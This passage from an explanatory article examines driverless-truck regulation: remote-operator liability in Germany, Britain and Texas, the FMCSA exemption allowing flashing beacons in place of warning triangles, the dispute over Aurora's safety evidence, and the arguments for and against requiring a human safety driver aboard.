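Under the German remote-driving ordinance that took effect in December 2025, a person who steers a vehicle from a distance is legally its driver. An operator who only approves the truck's proposed path has the duties of a supervisor instead, so the distinction between advising and driving affects the operator's own liability.

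American federal law has no comparable requirements for remote operators, which was one reason for Senator Markey's inquiry. Hauling an 80,000-pound load requires a commercial licence, but a remote operator who helps the same truck by identifying a shape ahead as a shadow may not need one.

### Who pays after a crash?

If a remote operator makes that mistake and the truck hits a parked car in Germany, the car's owner can claim from the truck's keeper without proving that anyone was careless. In Britain, if the truck is insured and was driving itself, the insurer pays the owner and then tries to recover the money from the company responsible, so the owner doesn't have to argue about the software there either.

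In Texas, the owner of the damaged property would normally have to show that somebody was negligent or that a product was defective. The possible defendants include the carrier, the operator's employer, the developer of the driving system and the truck maker, and each could blame another. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the driving system the "operator" for enforcing traffic laws, but it does not establish who pays for the damage.

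Liability is simpler while Aurora runs the trucks itself. Once customers run them, a claim would probably go first to the customer as the carrier, although the remote advice might have come from Aurora. Contracts can divide the cost between the two companies, but a victim is not a party to those contracts and may need the recording of the remote session to find out what happened.

### Warning beacons instead of triangles

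Even where a state allows an empty cab, the federal rule on roadside warning triangles was written for trucks with somebody aboard to set them out. Within ten minutes of stopping on a highway, a truck's driver must place one warning device about 10 feet from the truck and another about 100 feet away, both in the direction of approaching traffic, and a third about 100 feet away in the opposite direction. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) adds that near a bend or the crest of a hill, a device must be 100 to 500 feet from the truck, towards whatever blocks the view.

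The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused a request from Waymo and Aurora to use flashing lights instead of placing warning triangles around a stopped truck (*Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*, 2024). Aurora sued, then dropped the case after the agency granted a temporary waiver in October 2025. On 7 October 2026 the agency approved an exemption that lasts until 7 October 2031, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light*.

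Carriers have to meet several conditions, according to Garner-Bunch (2026) in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*. The amber beacons must be visible from the front and rear and start flashing within five minutes of a stop, and the ordinary hazard lights must stay on. Carriers have five days to report any crash that involves a required use of the beacons, and they must also file a report every year. These reports address one of the agency's objections to the earlier request, which was that it lacked ways to monitor safety.

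The law lets the agency grant an exemption if operating under it would probably be at least as safe as following the existing rule. Aurora's application, published in FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), relied partly on three months of experience under the waiver. Its 34 trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles, and none had been in a collision while stopped with its beacons on.

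The mileage is almost irrelevant, because the beacons matter only when a truck has stopped. They flashed for nearly 10 hours in all. By the rule of three, no collisions in 10 hours is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 an hour, or one collision for every three hours and twenty minutes by the roadside. The true rate is surely much lower, but this experience shows mainly that the beacons lit up when needed, and can't show that they are as safe as triangles.

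Aurora therefore needed its other evidence, two studies from 2022. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute did one, sponsored by Waymo, and Aurora did the other itself. OOIDA replied that the test sites did not represent the range of weather, lighting and roads that truckers face. It also asked what would happen if the truck lay on its side or its lights failed.

The agency answered that triangles fall over too, and that drivers sometimes misplace them or are too badly hurt to set them out. It had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often. This is a reasonable reply about failures, but a lack of data is weak support for finding that beacons are at least as safe.

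The industry's best argument for the beacons is that nobody has to walk along the shoulder in traffic. The beacons can also start at once, while a driver may legally take ten minutes to place the triangles. Marc Scribner, a transport analyst at the Reason Foundation, argues in the foundation's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) that regulators had no evidence for the triangle rule either. If he is right, neither device had been well tested when the agency compared them.

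OOIDA's objection is strongest at bends and hills. A motorist at 65 miles an hour who passes a triangle 500 feet before a stopped truck has just over five seconds before reaching it. If the truck is hidden beyond a crest, a light on its cab may not give the motorist that warning. On a straight road the light could well work better than a triangle, because a flashing light high on the cab should be easier to notice from far off than a reflector near the ground. A driverless truck could be programmed to avoid stopping just past a crest, but it may have no choice if it fails suddenly.

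In September 2026 Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a cargo van, challenged the earlier waivers in court, arguing that they put him in particular danger where Aurora's trucks run. The agency called the danger speculative, and on 5 October a federal appeals court refused to suspend the waiver while it considered the case. The same day, Giannoulias asked the court to reconsider, claiming to have internal documents and videos from an Aurora employee. Aurora asked the court to seal them as proprietary, and the material cannot count as evidence for either side until someone examines it.

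### Should the law require a person aboard?

Some unions and legislators want to take the decision away from developers. In Nevada, the Teamsters supported SB 395, a bill that would have required a trained human safety operator behind the wheel of every commercial vehicle over 26,000 pounds. It passed the state senate but failed in the assembly (Hayek, 2026, *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*). California's legislature passed similar bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

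Peter Finn, a Teamsters leader, defended the Nevada bill as a way to protect union jobs and the middle class from "dangerous and inferior technology". His claims about jobs and technology need different evidence. A legal requirement would certainly preserve some driving jobs, at least while carriers still bought the trucks, but we don't yet know whether the technology is inferior.

That uncertainty is the best safety argument for keeping a person aboard. Somebody in the cab can correct mistakes the system has not detected and help at the roadside. OOIDA argues that human drivers matter most when complex systems fail. The mining accidents partly support this, since several began with a failed connection or a wrong assignment in the control system.

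The best evidence against requiring safety drivers is that they are unreliable watchers, especially in a truck that rarely needs correcting. A requirement would also put them at risk in any crash and remove most of the reason to buy the truck. If driverless trucks turn out to be safer than human drivers, a law that keeps carriers from buying them would lead to more deaths. But developers still have to prove that the trucks are safer, so this last argument cannot justify removing the safety driver now.

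A legislature would also have to decide what the person on board is there to do. Aurora's observers satisfied PACCAR by sitting in the driver's seat, but Aurora said they did not supervise the driving. A law that required only a person's presence would provide roadside help but nobody to catch the system's mistakes. The Nevada bill was clearer because it specified a trained operator at the wheel.

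A temporary requirement is easier to defend than a permanent one. It keeps someone in the cab to watch the system while it is new to a type of road, when undetected errors are most likely, and it ends before carriers have to plan their business around paying for both a driver and the automation. It is also cheap. At the average American driver cost of $1.03 a mile, keeping a driver aboard for 500,000 miles costs a developer about $515,000. Even 5 million miles would cost about $5 million, a tiny fraction of Aurora's annual loss.
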